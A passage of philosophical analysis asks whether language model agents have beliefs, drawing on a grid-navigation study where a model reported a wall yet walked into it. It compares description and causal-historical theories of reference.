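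Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a model navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it. They also tried to redirect its moves by adding activity associated with a different move. This worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding activity in a random direction. Inserting a sentence that recommended another move worked in at least 62.5% of cases, even when the model had almost settled on its choice.

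Such results show that the models have no beliefs about the wall or the opponent only if a state has to guide action reliably to be a belief, and only if the researchers looked at the right state. The second condition is doubtful. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model's choice may depend on a richer representation that their probe captured only in part. Okcu and colleagues likewise say that their failed edits do not rule out that the model uses the information.

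Alternatively, one could conclude that the models do have beliefs, but ones that guide action less reliably than people expected. This assumes that something other than reliably guiding action makes the states beliefs. On the description theory, the states would have to fit the remaining descriptions of belief closely enough, and the way people use the word "belief" may not settle how close is enough.

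On the causal-historical theory, the second conclusion is easier to defend for people than for models, because the samples that fixed the reference of "belief" included people's states but not models' states. Claiming that a model has surprising beliefs therefore first requires evidence that its states are of the same kind as ours.

A model's failure to act on available information could even be part of that evidence. Jenson's case against belief rests partly on similar failures in people. If models and people failed in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, the failures would count in favour of beliefs in models on the causal-historical theory.
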